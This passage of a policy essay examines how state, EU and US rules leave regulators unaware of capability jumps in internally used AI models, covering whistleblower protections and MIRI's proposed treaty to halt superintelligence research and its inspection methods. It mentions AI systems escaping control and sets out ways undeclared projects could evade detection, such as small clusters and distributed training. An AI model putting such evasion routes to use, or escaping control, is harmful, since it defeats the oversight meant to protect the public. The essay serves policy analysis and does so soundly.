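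Both states exempt the summaries from their public records laws. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, an earlier version of the bill would have required companies to publish their assessments of internal models. Both states still require a public report when a company deploys a model, but they define deployment as making it available to a third party. A company can therefore avoid the report by keeping a model internal, which is much the same loophole OpenBrain uses in *AI 2027*.

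California's law could miss a jump because companies report on risk rather than capability. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The AI system must also contribute to the incident by helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful supervision, or escaping control. A company whose research had doubled in speed would have little to report if it didn't think the speedup made such an incident more likely.

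Officials may also not hear of a jump for three months if it happens just after a company sends its summary. Even then, other parts of government may not find out. California's officials can forward incident and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but the clause that allows this doesn't mention the summaries on internal use.

New York's officials can share the summaries with other government bodies and can add reporting requirements later. The governor signed the final version of the law in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law covers only models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York, so it may not cover a model that a company builds and uses entirely in California.

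European officials should learn much more about methods, because a company's report must describe anything that materially changes the risks, such as a new architecture that makes models much more capable. The report must also outline how the company plans to improve the model over the next six months, including by using other AI systems. Some of this is the kind of information that Anthropic removed from METR's assessment.

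The European code's weakness is its timing. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release. If a company used a new model internally for that long today, California would normally receive two summaries before the launch, while the European AI Office might not see the full report until launch day. The Office might have some warning, because signatories must estimate when they will have a model that reaches a higher level of risk than their existing ones.

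It is unclear whether the AI Act covers a model that a company never sells. The Act applies to a company that puts an AI system into service for its own use in the EU, but Apollo Research points out that for general-purpose models, the same clause mentions only placing them on the market. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) narrows this gap by counting a model as on the market if a company builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. It also excludes the riskiest models from the exception for purely internal use.

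The Act's second exception, for AI that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development, may matter more. Pistillo argues that the Act otherwise covers most internal use. A company could claim this exemption for a model used only to do AI research, and if regulators agreed, the exemption would cover the use most likely to produce a hidden jump.

### Who can safely speak up

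Whistleblowers could fill some of these gaps. California gives special protection to employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents. They may report concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Large companies must also give them a way to report anonymously within the company and send monthly updates on any investigation.

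Employees who don't work on risk have protection when they report a violation of the law, but a hidden jump may not violate any law. If one of these employees discovers that an internal model can suddenly do a month of research in a day, SB 53 may not protect them for telling anyone. It doesn't protect risk staff either if they go to a newspaper. Legislators also removed contractors from the bill's protections.

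AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) recommends protecting reports of any danger to public health or safety, regardless of how the AI system might cause it. New York's general whistleblower law already covers such dangers, which partly makes up for the lack of a whistleblower clause in the RAISE Act. Under the EU code, one sign of a healthy company culture is that the company does not retaliate against people who report to the authorities, and METR notes that employees whose contracts fall under EU law also have enforceable protection. Illinois may go furthest, because from 2027 it will forbid companies to punish employees who disclose a violation of its AI law in good faith. The rule does not specify whom they must tell, so METR thinks it may cover disclosures to the press.

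### Thirty days before release

The US federal government's arrangement is tied to a model's release date. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI also initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's October 2026 analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, called the result a licensing system in practice.

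Thirty days' notice before a release may cover only a small part of the time a model spends inside a company. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for 42 days before the company announced it, so 30 days' notice would have given officials access on day 12. They would have had no access to GPT-4 for its first five months. If a company never releases its best model, the notice period never starts. Companies may also be less willing to volunteer bad news to officials who have shown that they can take a model off the market.

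By early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). The tests may need to stay private, but the government could publish the rules for who sees the results and what would lead officials to delay a release without showing a rival how to build a better model. Voters can't judge whether the government is using its access well without seeing those rules. The UK committee that asked for METR's unredacted assessment would also have to decide how much it could tell the public.

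### A secret that officials announced

In the week of 30 November 2026, American officials urged a faster switch to newer encryption because of unpublished discoveries about the cryptography now in use, but said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat." In December, The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed the discoveries and said they were separate from results Anthropic had just published on a different kind of cryptography.

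Anthropic published its results with proofs, and an outside panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, soon concluded that the new attack did not break the American standards. Outsiders cannot check the unpublished discoveries in this way, so the public has to trust the officials' judgement of how serious those discoveries are.

Still, partial disclosure suits encryption fairly well. A replacement already exists, and an organisation can install it without knowing how the attack on the old system works. Replacing encryption takes years, so an early warning is valuable. Attackers learn from the warning that there is something to find, but cryptography in current use is a large area to search.

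A similar announcement about AI would be less useful if it concerned a training method rather than a capability. If officials said that an unnamed company had found a much better way to train models, rivals would have a reason to look for it, but a hospital or a bank would not know how to respond. If officials instead said that models could now break into a particular kind of computer system, owners of those systems could start protecting them.

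### MIRI's draft agreement

All these arrangements let companies continue the research and change only who hears about it, but MIRI has proposed stopping much of the research. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (November 2025) drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt, possibly for decades. They acknowledged that the political will for it did not yet exist.

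The draft limits both the size of training runs and research into making them more productive.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | Allowed freely |
| Research that advances towards superintelligence | Restricted |
| Research that would make violations harder to detect | Restricted |
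| Using existing AI systems | Allowed |

These limits are strict. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the maximum, and California's law doesn't apply below 10²⁶. The limits on research exist because better algorithms would otherwise let people build ever more capable systems without exceeding the training limits. The second kind of restricted research could include ways to train one model on many scattered computers, which would make the training harder to detect.

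MIRI's follow-up, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), divides restricted research into controlled research, which could continue under monitoring, and banned research, which would have to stop. Under the proposed rules, OpenAI and Anthropic could keep selling their existing models but would have to stop research on more capable ones.

An executive council would govern the agreement. The United States and China would be its first members and could admit others. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and inspections. Scher and colleagues want to keep the council small so that it can change the rules quickly, for example by lowering the training limits if algorithms improve.

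Each country would have to prohibit and prevent banned research within its own borders. The draft doesn't set penalties, though Scher thinks they could plausibly include prison. Countries that refused to cooperate could face export controls, sanctions and visa bans, and the coalition would disrupt their work on superintelligence if it had to. Unlike the "born secret" rule for nuclear weapons, which controls information, this agreement would mainly stop people from doing the research.

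### Finding a project that nobody has declared

Inspectors would start with chips, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised ones that only a few companies can make. The coalition would trace existing chips through sales records, compulsory reporting and intelligence, and track new ones from the factory. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common AI chip, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

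Electricity use is another clue. At about 700 watts each, 100,000 H100s use 70 megawatts, which is hard to hide. But 16 of them use about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car.

Much research fits within that limit. Scher cites an estimate that developers needed fewer than eight H100s for around half of the new techniques in two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a group that wanted to be sure of an idea would eventually need more chips and would be easier to catch. Inspectors are therefore more likely to detect a large test that confirms a jump than the original discovery.

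Better algorithms weaken even that signal. Suppose an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Sixteen of them would need about five years to train a model that takes 10²⁴ operations. If the efficiency of language models doubles every 8.4 months, the estimate that Kembery cites, then after about four years and eight months, training a model to the same level would take a hundredth as many operations, or 10²². The same 16 chips could perform those in about 18 days.

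The research ban is meant to prevent this. Scher informally guesses that it would cut effort on advanced AI research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, a hundredfold improvement would take at least 46 years. But effort is hard to control if AI systems do the research, since people can copy them freely and run smaller ones on ordinary computers. Kembery also suggests that AI systems that automate research could rapidly reduce the compute needed for dangerous abilities.

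Inspectors would therefore also need information from people. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of researchers have skills relevant to the most advanced AI, few enough for governments to watch or interview many of them. Some of his 28 suggestions have precedents:

- Governments could pay whistleblowers. An American programme for financial crimes offers 10% to 30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.
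- Inspectors could arrive at short notice and search any site, as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows, although no country has ever used that right.
- Auditors could work full time inside AI companies, as American nuclear inspectors have done at power plants since 1978.

Another suggestion is to test AI models for unexplained gains. If a model improved sharply without an approved change to account for it, inspectors would have reason to suspect banned research. This would test directly for hidden jumps, but only in models that inspectors knew about.

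### Objections to banning research

The hardest practical problem is deciding what to ban. A ban broad enough to cover the gamers who discovered chain-of-thought prompting would also restrict everyday use of AI, while a narrower one would miss discoveries like theirs. Safety research such as Anthropic's work on induction heads raises the same difficulty.

Scher and colleagues say the restrictions would be narrow, though they might later expand, and Scher leaves others to draw the exact boundary. The category of controlled research helps because doubtful projects could continue under supervision. But reviewers would have to recognise a dangerous insight before anyone had developed it, which Soares considered very hard. They would also have reason to block harmless work if they expected more blame for a disaster than for a lost discovery.

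Free speech is a bigger obstacle to banning publication than to banning experiments. In the United States a treaty can't override the First Amendment, and the government failed to stop *The Progressive* from publishing its article. But many algorithms can be explained in a paragraph, so the ideas would keep spreading if only experiments were banned. Scher's list therefore includes reviewing controlled research before publication and preventing the spread of algorithms. Such a review would resemble Breit's 1940 committee, except that researchers could not refuse to take part.

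Scientists would lose the right to publish and face other measures, which could include monitoring software on their computers, lie detectors and sting operations. Scher accepts that some measures might be undesirable and suggests ways to make others less intrusive. For example, an AI system could read a company's code and report only violations to inspectors, and an international judge could approve searches.

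Supporters of the agreement admit that it would deprive society of useful technology, and that bans are usually a poor way to deal with dangerous inventions. Their main reply is that superintelligence is uniquely dangerous, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify measures this severe. The argument is strong for anyone who accepts a probability that high, but someone who thinks the chance is one in 10,000, or that a ban would only move the research to less careful groups, could reasonably reject it.

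The agreement would also give two governments great power over a widely used technology. Kembery warns that excessive regulation of AI can entrench some people's values at the expense of others'. Scher and colleagues concede that their plan creates some risk of authoritarian rule, but think the present course creates more, since whoever controlled very powerful AI could use it for surveillance and repression. The United States and China would independently check each other's compliance. That would give each some protection against the other, but do little for people in smaller countries or for critics of either government.

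One of those governments might also cheat by running a secret project, which is the first threat on Scher's list, and it could use its own intelligence services to protect the project. Flyorov inferred that a secret project existed because scientists had stopped publishing, but that inference would not work under a worldwide ban, when nearly everyone would have stopped.
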